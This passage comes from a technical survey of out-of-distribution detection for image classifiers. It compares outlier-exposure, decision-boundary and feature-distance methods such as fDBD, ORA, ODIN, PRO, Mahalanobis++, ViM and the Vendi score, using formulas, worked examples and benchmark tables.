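With ImageNet as the normal data, RecOE had an FPR95 of 36.3%, compared with 61.9% for plain outlier exposure. On near-OOD inputs, it reached 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for the next-best method. The second subspace contributed little, since a version with only the normal subspace reached 38.2%. Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc detector that uses no outliers, also beat plain outlier exposure, with an FPR95 of 49.5%.

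### Whether the boundary holds for other outliers

All these methods assume that a boundary learned from one set of anomalies will also exclude others. According to *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), an ordinary classifier generalises well if the training outliers are representative, but if they cover only one side of the normal data, it learns no boundary on the other side. Training on random photographs did little to help the detector find small defects on manufactured products. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that fully representative outliers are hard to find in practice, and proposes a detector for text that can train with many, few or no outliers.

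Wan and colleagues' results allow a direct check. The table gives FPR95 for the softmax baseline, plain outlier exposure and AOE.

| Normal data | Test inputs | Softmax | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
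| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

For both CIFAR datasets, the training outliers were photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and the near-OOD test sets included other Tiny ImageNet categories. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure greatly improved detection on the near-OOD sets, which resembled the training outliers, but hardly improved it on digits, textures and scenes.

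Part of the near-OOD gain may come from superficial differences between datasets. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between the normal data and the outliers, such as a difference in image style. For ImageNet-200, both the normal images and the outliers came from ImageNet, so there were few such differences to exploit, and outlier exposure barely improved on the baseline.

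RecOE is also sensitive to the choice of outliers. Its large gain on ImageNet came with outliers from ImageNet-21K, a collection with thousands of categories. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE lowered FPR95 only from 69.2% to 63.6%. Its AUROC was 0.808, below the 0.858 of plain outlier exposure.

Generated and borrowed outliers can each cover cases that the other misses. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to separate handwritten zeros from ones, then added zeros with half of their pixels blanked out to the test. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the plain classifier recognised 54% of the intact zeros. With DROCC's shell search added to its training, it recognised 98%. The search generates points close to the normal data, and training on them helped the network reject damaged zeros, which training on the ones had not done.

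Methods that train without outliers may still need them for tuning. For CIFAR-10, Cai and Fan recommend values of λ from 5 to 50 depending on the class, and the optimiser and learning rate vary too. A user without anomalies cannot compute an AUROC to guide those choices. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) applied DROCC to particle collisions and trained it on background events alone, but added simulated signals to the validation data to stabilise it and choose its settings.

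## Scoring by the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer

The detectors in the previous section train on anomalies, which someone has to generate or obtain. A post-hoc detector can instead measure how far an input lies from a trained classifier's existing class boundaries. This assumes that the classifier places familiar inputs deep inside the region of their class and unfamiliar ones near a boundary. The smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer should then be large for normal inputs and small for novel ones.

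Training gives some reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to lie closer to the decision boundaries, because the cross-entropy loss pushes normal inputs away from them and nothing pushes unfamiliar inputs in the same way. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, checked this on a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The digits lay 5.86 from the boundary on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62, while FashionMNIST's images of clothes lay 4.77 away, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The clothes were closer on average, but the groups overlap, and the AUROC would be about 0.86 if both sets of distances followed normal distributions.

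### fDBD: distance to the boundary between two classes

Finding the nearest class boundary in input space takes a slow search because a deep network's boundaries have complicated shapes. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, instead measure the distance to the boundary in feature space. Their detector, fDBD, uses the features z from the layer before the output. The network is linear from there, so the logit of class c is w_c·z + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant called the bias.

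The boundary between the predicted class y and another class c is where their two logits are equal. This is a flat surface, and the distance from z to it is

D_c(z) = |(w_y − w_c)·z + (b_y − b_c)| / ‖w_y − w_c‖.

The numerator is the gap between two logits that the classifier has already computed. The denominator depends only on the pair of classes, so the detector can compute it in advance. fDBD then averages over the K − 1 classes that the network did not predict and divides by the distance from z to μ, the mean of the training features:

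R(z) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ D_c(z) / ‖z − μ‖.

A small R signals novelty, so the novelty score is s(x) = −R(z).

Suppose there are two classes, the weight difference is (3, 4), with length 5, there is no bias, and the mean is at the origin. For the feature (2, 1), the logit gap is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. The feature lies √5 ≈ 2.24 from the mean, which gives a ratio of 0.89. For the feature (1, −0.5), the gap is 3 − 2 = 1, the distance is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.18. The second feature has the lower ratio, so it counts as more novel.

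Liu and Qin divide a feature's distance from the boundaries by its distance from the mean because they found that both ID and OOD features tend to lie farther from the boundaries when they are farther from the mean. In a model where each class is a round Gaussian cluster, they prove that ID features lie farther from the nearest boundary, on average, than OOD features at the same distance from the mean. The theorem covers distances from one to five times the standard deviation of a cluster.

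With ImageNet as the normal data, the division raised the average AUROC over four test sets from 0.865 to 0.893. The gain was largest on textures, where AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.921.

### Why the formula is a lower bound

With more than two classes, reaching the surface where the logits of y and c are equal may not be enough to change the answer to c, because a third class may have a higher logit there. For example, suppose a network has a single feature z and three classes with logits z, 1 and −z. At z = 3 it predicts the first class. The first and third logits are equal at z = 0, so the formula gives a distance of 3 to the third class. But at z = 0 the second class has the highest logit, and the third class has the highest only below z = −1, so the true distance is 4.

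The region of class c is the set of features for which c scores higher than every other class, but the formula only requires c to score higher than y. Dropping the other requirements can only enlarge the region, so the formula never overestimates the distance to the region of c. It is exact for the class with the nearest boundary, because no other class can outscore y before the feature reaches that boundary.

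Liu and Qin compared the formula with an iterative search for the smallest change to the features that produces a chosen class. The search can only overestimate the distance, and the two results differed by less than 1.5%, so the true value lies within that margin. The search took 992 milliseconds per image for each class, while the classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the formula.

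### What fDBD achieves

On ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50, fDBD had an average FPR95 of 51.2%, compared with 67.0% for softmax probability and 54.0% for distance to the nearest training features (covered in the next section). On CIFAR-10, fDBD averaged 31.1%, softmax probability 60.8% and nearest-feature distance 33.7%. Using networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which draws features of the same class together and separates those of different classes, lowered fDBD's average to 32.8% on ImageNet and 11.9% on CIFAR-10. All the test sets were far-OOD, such as house numbers, scenes and textures.

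These results do not show that distance to a boundary is a better signal than the logits themselves. The energy score, −log Σ exp(z_k), uses only the logits z_k. Liu and Qin combined each score, fDBD and energy, with Scale, which rescales each feature vector according to how much of its total comes from its largest activations. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell to 20.9% for fDBD and 20.0% for the energy score.

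### Relative angles and the farthest boundary

Demirel and colleagues describe the same geometry with a triangle whose corners are the mean of the training features, the feature z, and the nearest point to z on the boundary between two classes. Their detector, ORA, uses the angle θ at the mean. In the two-class example, θ is 63° for (2, 1) and 10° for (1, −0.5).

By the law of sines, the fDBD ratio for one class is sin θ / sin α, where α is the angle at the boundary point. If the boundary passes through the mean, as in the example, α is 90° and the ratio is sin θ. Demirel and colleagues argue that sin α is about the same for ID and OOD inputs, so dividing by it adds only noise.

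θ and the fDBD ratio stay the same if a network multiplies all its features by a constant, whereas the raw distance grows with the features. This insensitivity to scale lets a detector add scores from different networks. Adding the ORA scores of three ImageNet networks gave an FPR95 of 22.5%, compared with 25.0% for the best single network.

ORA also takes the largest angle over all the classes, whereas fDBD averages its ratios. An ablation on the contrastively trained ResNet-50 suggests that this explains the improvement:

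| How ORA combines the angles | FPR95, ImageNet | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 79.2% | 0.814 |
| Average angle | 32.8% | 0.929 |
| Largest angle | 25.0% | 0.943 |

The average angle does no better than fDBD, which also has an FPR95 of 32.8%, so removing sin α made no difference.

The smallest angle (top row) measures how close the nearest boundary is, and it performs by far the worst of the three, which is a problem for the premise. Liu and Qin also found that fDBD improves as it includes more of the distant boundaries. A normal photograph of one dog breed may lie close to the boundary with a similar breed, but it should be clearly different from a teapot. The useful signal is apparently how firmly the network rules out unrelated classes, and the smallest change that alters its answer contains little of that information.

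Across nine ImageNet networks, ORA had an average FPR95 of 38.3%, compared with 41.5% for the next-best method and 43.9% for fDBD. It was the best method on four of the nine. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ORA's FPR95 was 30.9% and fDBD's was 31.1%. ORA also works with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, by placing each boundary where an image is equally similar to two class names. With CLIP, its FPR95 was 25.9%, slightly worse than fDBD's 25.2%. On near-OOD images, ORA's average FPR95 was 57% even with the network on which it did best.

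### Searching for the actual crossing

A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that receives a different answer from the original. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, replace fDBD's formula with the distance from an input to a counterfactual for each class that the network did not predict. They keep the average over classes and the division by distance from the mean. They define the score for both inputs and features, but test it only on features because searching for counterfactuals among inputs can be slow.

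NNCE and NICE are two methods of searching for a small change to an input that alters the classifier's answer. NNCE, the simpler method, returns the nearest training example that the network assigns to another class. NICE starts from the input and copies values from that example until the answer changes. Neither method looks for the exact point where the answer changes, so both overestimate the distance to the decision boundary.

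With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the NNCE version had an FPR95 of 13.8%, compared with 51.4% for fDBD. NNCE measures how far an input lies from the training examples of other classes, which may be a better signal than the position of the boundary. Stoica and colleagues instead credit a more accurate distance, but Liu and Qin's formula was already within 1.5% of the true distance in their own test. NICE also finds closer counterfactuals than NNCE, so its distance is more accurate, but its FPR95 was higher, at 22.3%.

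The advantage did not carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the better version had an FPR95 of 25.8%, compared with 23.8% for fDBD. On ImageNet-200, its average was lower than fDBD's (33.6% versus 35.0%), but only because of one test set, OpenImage-O, where it scored 1.6% and fDBD scored 27.2%. On the other three test sets, fDBD was better by six to seven points.

Scoring an image against 100 classes took 8.7 milliseconds on a 28-core processor. Using only the 25 most probable classes cut this to 2.2 milliseconds and raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by about one point. The search also gives the user an explanation. In one example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The retrieved training images showed that the 8's features were closer to those of a 2 than to those of any 3, and that the 8 looked unlike both.

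### ODIN: raising the confidence

Another approach is to change the input slightly and see how the network's confidence responds. The classic example is ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017. It first divides the logits by a temperature T, so that softmax gives probabilities p_k(x; T). It then moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest probability:

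x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log max_k p_k(x; T)).

The novelty score is −max_k p_k(x′; T). Ideally, confidence rises more for normal images than for novel ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

Liu and Qin ran ODIN with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. At such a high temperature, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, and the largest is approximately

1/K + (z_max − z̄)/(KT),

where z̄ is the average logit. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 0.3341, and logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 give 0.3335. The temperature therefore turns softmax probability into a measure of how far the top logit exceeds the average. This is close to what fDBD measures. If all its weight differences had the same length, fDBD's average distance would be proportional to the same gap.

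Results for ODIN vary greatly between tests. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of scenes as the novel data, Liu and Qin found that ODIN lowered the FPR95 of softmax probability from 62.6% to 41.5%. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of network and the same two datasets but found that ODIN raised FPR95 from 42.5% to 70.3%. They explain that the network's confidence in normal images is often already close to its maximum, so ODIN's step mostly raises its confidence in near-OOD images.

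### PRO: the lowest confidence nearby

Chen and colleagues reverse the direction of the step. Their method, PRO, looks for the lowest confidence g within a small box around the input:

g*(x) = min g(x + δ), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

The novelty score is −g*(x). PRO approximates the minimum by taking up to seven steps of size ε, each in the direction that lowers confidence. A step can overshoot and raise the confidence, so PRO keeps the lowest confidence found, including that of the original image. The algorithm does not keep the image inside the box, so K steps can change a pixel by as much as Kε.

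PRO relies on the observation that confidence falls further under perturbation for OOD inputs on average, but a larger fall does not by itself improve detection. With two classes, a logit gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993 and a gap of 1 gives 0.731. If a perturbation reduces both gaps by 0.5, the confidences become 0.989 and 0.622. The second falls much further, but the two inputs stay in the same order. PRO can change the ranking only if the same perturbation reduces the logit gap by different amounts for different inputs.

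If adversarial training keeps the expected worst-case cross-entropy loss within the box below E, the expected lowest confidence on normal inputs is above exp(−E), which is 0.61 for E = 0.5. The theory covers only normal inputs, so the evidence that confidence falls lower on OOD inputs is experimental.

The table compares plain softmax probability with PRO applied to it, on networks trained in the standard way.

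| Normal data | Test inputs | Softmax FPR95 | PRO FPR95 | Softmax AUROC | PRO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.2% | 35.2% | 0.880 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.7% | 29.5% | 0.907 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 56.1% | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.7% | 58.5% | 0.778 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet | Near-OOD | 65.7% | 65.0% | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| ImageNet | Far-OOD | 51.5% | 52.9% | 0.852 | 0.855 |

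The only large gain is in FPR95 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, where AUROC rises by just 0.011. Chen and colleagues found that with more classes, the same perturbation also lowers confidence in normal images more, which removes the difference PRO uses.

PRO worked better on a CIFAR-10 network chosen for its robustness to damaged images. Its average FPR95 was 19.8% when combined with a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities, compared with 42.9% for that entropy score alone and 30.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. These figures depend on step sizes and step counts that Chen and colleagues tuned on the benchmark's validation data. A later section describes a 2026 audit in which a perturbation detector did not beat simple baselines.

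### Local flatness

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure curvature instead of searching for a perturbation. They first looked at the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature in any direction averaged 203 on normal data, 1,228 on near-OOD data and 3,417 on far-OOD data. The order was the same for CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet.

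Measuring this curvature for every input would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of log Σ exp(z_k) with respect to the features. Because the last layer is linear, the total curvature, or trace of the Hessian, has a simple form:

trace = Σ p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖², with w̄ = Σ p_k w_k.

This quantity is the spread of the class weights around their average, with each class weighted by its softmax probability. If one class has all the probability, the spread is zero. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between their weights, where p is the probability of one class, so it is largest on the decision boundary. In the earlier example, it is 0.001 for (2, 1) and 4.9 for (1, −0.5).

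Feature vectors z with large norms produce large logits, which push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and flatten the curve. FOLD therefore divides the features by ‖z‖^α before computing the trace. The best α was near 1 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 on ImageNet. Setting α to 1 on ImageNet-200 lowered the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.622.

With α fixed by hand, FOLD averaged an AUROC of 0.872 over four normal datasets, compared with 0.862 for nearest-neighbour distance, and took about as long as an ordinary run of the classifier. Park and colleagues also chose α automatically without OOD examples, by deleting the correct class's logit for ID inputs to imitate an input from an unknown class. FOLD's average then fell to 0.862, the same as nearest-neighbour distance.

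### TriScore and its boundary probe

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, estimate the distance to a boundary from a margin and its gradient. The margin Δ is the top logit minus the average of the next four. If Δ changed at a constant rate, the smallest change to the features h that brought it to zero would have length

d = |Δ| / ‖∇_h Δ‖.

The boundary probe is −log d², so it is high when a small change would alter the classifier's answer. The two-class example has only one competing logit, so d equals the exact distances of 2 and 0.2, and the probe gives −1.4 and 3.2. TriScore averages the probe over the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. It combines this average with an energy score and a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ between the three versions, giving more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the input.

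On standard OOD tests with four ImageNet networks, TriScore had an average AUROC of 0.827, lower than seven of the 15 detectors it was compared with. Gursoy and Mansard found that on ordinary in-distribution images, the probe closely follows softmax confidence and predicts which images the classifier gets wrong. It therefore tends to flag hard in-distribution examples, such as an ambiguous photograph of a known animal, which lie near a decision boundary but aren't novel.

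TriScore did better at detecting normal images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. It had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, although the averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. The attacks did not target TriScore itself, and Gursoy and Mansard report that attacks designed to evade it succeed.

### An input deep inside the wrong region

A class region has no outer limit, so an input can lie far from all the training data and still be deep inside one, where no small change alters the answer. The table adds such a feature, (200, 100), to the two-class example, with (2, 1) representing normal data. The row on lowest confidence uses the features as the inputs.

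| Measurement | Signals novelty | (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (200, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | A small value | 2 | 0.2 | 200 |
| fDBD ratio | A small value | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Relative angle | A small value | 63° | 10° | 63° |
| Lowest confidence, changes up to 0.1 | A small value | 0.9999 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Curvature, α = 0 | A large value | 0.001 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Curvature, α = 1 | A large value | 0.28 | 5.1 | 0.28 |
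| Boundary probe | A large value | −1.4 | 3.2 | −10.6 |

Every measurement flags (1, −0.5), but none ranks (200, 100) as more novel than (2, 1). Raw distance, lowest confidence, unnormalised curvature and the boundary probe all score (200, 100) as more normal. Dividing by the distance from the mean, or by the full length of the feature, makes the two points tie. Counterfactual distance fails too. From a very distant point, every training example is about as far away as the mean, so the ratio approaches 1. A higher ratio counts as more normal, and Stoica and colleagues report an average of 0.32 for normal CIFAR-10 images with NNCE.

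On the circle, with the classifier that separates left from right, C = (1.3, 0) has an fDBD ratio of 1, the same as the training point A = (1, 0). Raw distance detects only one novel point, the empty centre B, which lies on the boundary. fDBD loses B too, because dividing by the distance from the mean gives 0/0 at B and 1 at a point just to its right, the same as at A.

Standard image tests rarely expose this failure. In Liu and Qin's ImageNet experiments, distance from the mean alone gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.59, so the novel images lay about as far out as the normal ones. Yet in Chetan and Kwatra's experiments on synthetic shapes, an ordinary classifier gave answers with almost full confidence on inputs far from all the data. To reject such inputs, a detector needs information about where the training features lie, which the class boundaries alone do not provide.

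## Scoring by distance between learned features

Boundary-based detectors can accept a feature deep inside a class region, however far it is from the training data. A distance score can flag such a feature because it measures how far it is from the training features. Pixel distances are simpler to compute but reflect content poorly, as the earlier example of a brightened photograph showed. A classifier learns to give objects of the same class similar features despite differences in lighting and position, so feature distances follow content more closely.

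Using learned features instead of pixels helps greatly with near-OOD inputs. SCOPED, the detector that divides slope by curvature, had an AUROC of 0.477 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when it worked on pixels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applied the same ratio to the features of a large pretrained network and got 0.969. Part of that gain may come from the pretraining, which used far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

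### Mahalanobis distance

Features usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same straight-line distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let z be the features of an input x, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the training features around their own class averages. The squared distance and the novelty score are

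d²(z, μ_c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),  s(x) = min_c d²(z, μ_c).

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared displacements, each divided by its coordinate's variance. With variances of 9 and 0.25, a displacement of 3 along the first axis gives a squared distance of 3²/9 = 1. A displacement of 1.5 along the second axis is half as long but gives a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9.

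Scoring by this distance is the same as fitting a Gaussian density to the features of each class. The negative log-density of a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ is

−log p(z | c) = ½ d²(z, μ_c) + ½ log det(2πΣ).

The last term is the same for every class because the classes share Σ, so the class with the smallest distance gives z the highest density. In the example, the two displacements lower the log-density by 0.5 and 4.5 nats from its peak.

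*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this score for deep networks. It used features from several layers, but most later work uses only the last layer before the logits, according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025). *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers using confidence scores instead of distances. The final layer was usually the best single choice, but averaging the scores of selected layers helped some networks, especially versions of CLIP.

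The circle example shows how much the class averages matter. If we fit one Gaussian to the whole circle, the squared distance is 2 at every training point, 0 at B in the centre and 3.4 at C outside, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the left and right halves are separate classes, each with its own average, B scores higher than about 89% of the training points and the AUROC rises to about 0.90. The remaining errors involve training points near the top and bottom of the circle, because a half-circle is not shaped like a Gaussian.

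Relative Mahalanobis distance fits an additional Gaussian to all the training features together, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and subtracts its squared distance:

s(x) = min_c d²(z, μ_c) − d₀²(z, μ₀).

Apart from a constant, this is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, like the background ratio for generative models. Another variant uses d₀² alone and so needs no class labels.

### The length of the features

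Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others. A SwinV2 transformer they tested classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly but had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of photographs screened to exclude ImageNet's classes. A vision transformer with a lower accuracy of 84.5% had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the 1,024 features of a SwinV2 class followed a Gaussian, their vectors would all have about the same length. The actual lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Short vectors got low novelty scores whether the image was normal or novel, and many novel images had short vectors.

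Black or single-colour images often have short vectors too, because they activate the network weakly. The SwinV2 detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images like these, where failing means an FPR95 of at least 10%. A Gaussian fitted to features can therefore produce a form of the likelihood paradox, in which simple images again look normal.

The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and scoring inputs. The SwinV2 detector then passed all 17 tests, and its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 over five test sets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalisation made results worse on only three networks, two of which were vision transformers whose feature lengths already roughly fit the Gaussian assumption.

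Normalisation also removes any novelty signal in a feature's length. On the circle, it moves C onto the training point A. In the earlier two-class example, it makes the distant feature (200, 100) identical to the normal feature (2, 1), so the detector again accepts the kind of input that distance scores should reject. The image results suggest that such inputs are uncommon in standard tests, but they may still occur in deployment.

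Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat normalisation as a matter of degree:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

With β = 0 the feature vectors stay the same, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. With β = 0.5, a vector of length 100 shrinks to length 10. The best β varied widely between networks and test sets. It was sometimes negative, and a negative β exaggerates differences in length.

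### Which feature geometry suits Mahalanobis distance

Janiak and colleagues compared Mahalanobis variants across many pretrained image networks to see which properties of the features predict good detection. Classification accuracy did not reliably predict it, since a network that was more than ten percentage points more accurate than another was not necessarily better at detection. Relative Mahalanobis distance helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

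Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions in feature space to reach their best performance, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance directions, along which normal data barely differ. Discarding low-variance directions to save computation could therefore remove most of the signal.

The best predictor found for how well a network detects out-of-distribution data was the product m|s|, computed from normal data alone. Here m is the average local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the features vary in around each point, and |s| measures how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest direction to the smallest, on a logarithmic scale. Across networks, a lower m|s| correlated with better detection.

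To explain why geometry matters, they split the squared distance into the squared length of the displacement and a factor for its direction. In the worked example, the displacement of 3 has squared length 9 and factor 1/9, while the displacement of 1.5 has squared length 2.25 and factor 4. If normal inputs vary greatly in either squared length or factor, their scores spread out and are more likely to overlap with those of novel inputs. A larger displacement often comes with a smaller factor, which partly cancels the variation.

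Choosing β for each network by m|s|, which needs no OOD examples, gave an average FPR95 of 35.3% over 12 networks. The average was 37.2% with unchanged features and 36.0% with full normalisation, only 0.7 points worse than with the chosen β. The selection rule is also less principled than the correlation suggests. A low m|s| is better when comparing networks, but within one network the rule picks the β at the most pronounced turning point of m|s|, which is usually a maximum.

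### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score does not assume that classes have any particular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) normalises the features to length 1 and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training feature:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction.

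On the circle with dense training data, nearest-neighbour distance without normalisation gives almost exactly the true distances of 0 at A, 1 at B and 0.3 at C. Unlike a single Gaussian, it scores B, the centre, correctly. Normalisation would again move C to A, and it would leave B undefined because the centre has no direction.

The detector has to store the training features and search them for every input. Approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, so storage and access to the training data may be bigger obstacles than search time. On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, well above that of Mahalanobis++. One likely reason is that it weights all directions equally, while Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to those in which normal data vary little.

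### The energy score and ViM

The energy score uses the logits instead of the features:

s(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k).

Here z_k is the logit of class k. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy score of −4.07, and logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 give −1.68. The second input counts as more novel because its score is higher. Unlike softmax probability, the energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits.

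We can compare it directly with a Gaussian density. Suppose the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance and the network outputs the matching linear logits. Expanding the log-density gives

−log p(z) = energy + ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant,

where z is the feature vector. The energy score lacks the quadratic term, which grows with distance from the origin. Without it, a very distant feature can look extremely normal. If the two logits in the earlier example are plus and minus half their gap, the energy is −5 at (2, 1) and −500 at (200, 100). On the 44 networks, the energy score averaged an FPR95 of 53.0%, about the same as the 52.7% of softmax probability.

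Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the logits with distance in feature space because some novel inputs stand out in only one of the two. ViM finds the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features, after shifting them to absorb the last layer's biases. The residual r is the part of an input's feature vector outside that subspace. ViM turns its length into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

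z₀ = α‖r‖, with α = (sum of largest training logits) / (sum of training residual lengths).

The factor α puts the new logit on the same scale as the real ones, as *In or Out?* explains. The novelty score is the softmax probability of the extra class. If the largest logit averages 5 on the training data and the residual length averages 2, α is 2.5. An input with logits of 4, 1 and 0 then scores 0.17 with a residual length of 1 and 0.72 with a residual length of 2.

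This probability ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r‖ plus the energy score. ViM is therefore an energy score with a penalty for leaving the main feature subspace. The penalty lowers the average FPR95 on the 44 networks from 53.0% to 41.9%. It only detects novelty outside that subspace, so ViM relies on the logits alone within it.

### The Vendi Novelty Score

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an input would add to the diversity of the training data. They start from the Vendi Score, which can be thought of as the effective number of distinct items in a collection. For N features of length 1, the version they use for each class is

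VS₂ = 1 / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities, divided by N. If all features point the same way, VS₂ is 1. If they are all at right angles, it is N.

The novelty of x with respect to class c is the rise in log VS₂ when x joins that class. Calculating this exactly requires all the eigenvalues, so Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest, λ_c, and its direction u_c. They multiply the result by the class size N_c, since one new item changes a large class less. For a large class, their formula then simplifies to approximately

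2 (1 − (u_c · h)² / λ_c),

where h is the normalised feature vector of x. With λ_c = 0.8, an input whose squared cosine with u_c is 0.8 gets about 0, and one whose squared cosine is 0.2 gets about 1.5. In practice, then, the diversity calculation mostly measures the angle between the input and the main direction of the class. The full score adds these values for the most probable classes, weighted by a power of their softmax probabilities, and can subtract a similar term for the whole dataset.

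The table compares average FPR95 from three studies on the same five ImageNet test sets. The networks differ between columns, so only scores within a column are directly comparable.

| Score | Müller and Hein, 44 networks | Janiak and colleagues, 12 networks | Pasarkar and Dieng, 3 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.7% | 52.7% | 59.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
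| fDBD | 47.8% | – | 49.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 38.2% | – |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 36.0% | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 36.1% | 45.1% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | – | – | 39.0% |

Much of the Vendi score's lead comes from its use of softmax probabilities. When Pasarkar and Dieng gave relative Mahalanobis++ the same probability weights, its average AUROC on the three networks was 0.883, compared with 0.885 for the Vendi score. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 26.9% for the Vendi score and 27.5% for nearest-neighbour distance.

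Speed is the stronger argument for the Vendi score. With a ResNet-50, classifying and scoring an image took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 64.66 for relative Mahalanobis++. The Vendi score also worked just as well when fitted to only 1% of the training data, because it needs just one direction and one eigenvalue per class. Its three settings are chosen using a validation set with random noise as the novel data, which may not resemble the novel data in actual use.

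### Losses that shape the features

A distance score works best when each class is compact and the classes are far apart. Suppose two classes have averages of −5 and 5 on one axis, and a novel input falls at 0. If each class has a standard deviation of 3, the novel input's squared Mahalanobis distance to either class is 25/9 ≈ 2.8. About 95% of normal inputs have a squared distance below 3.84 from their class average, so a detector with that threshold accepts the novel input. If the standard deviation is 1, the squared distance is 25 and the detector rejects it.

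Cross-entropy only partly encourages this arrangement. Once the network classifies an input correctly, it can lower the loss further by making the feature vector longer, without moving it closer in angle to others of its class. Contrastive losses remove this option by fixing every vector's length at 1. One version gives each class a prototype p_c, a vector that represents the class, and minimises

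L = −log [ exp(p_y · z / τ) / Σ_c exp(p_c · z / τ) ],

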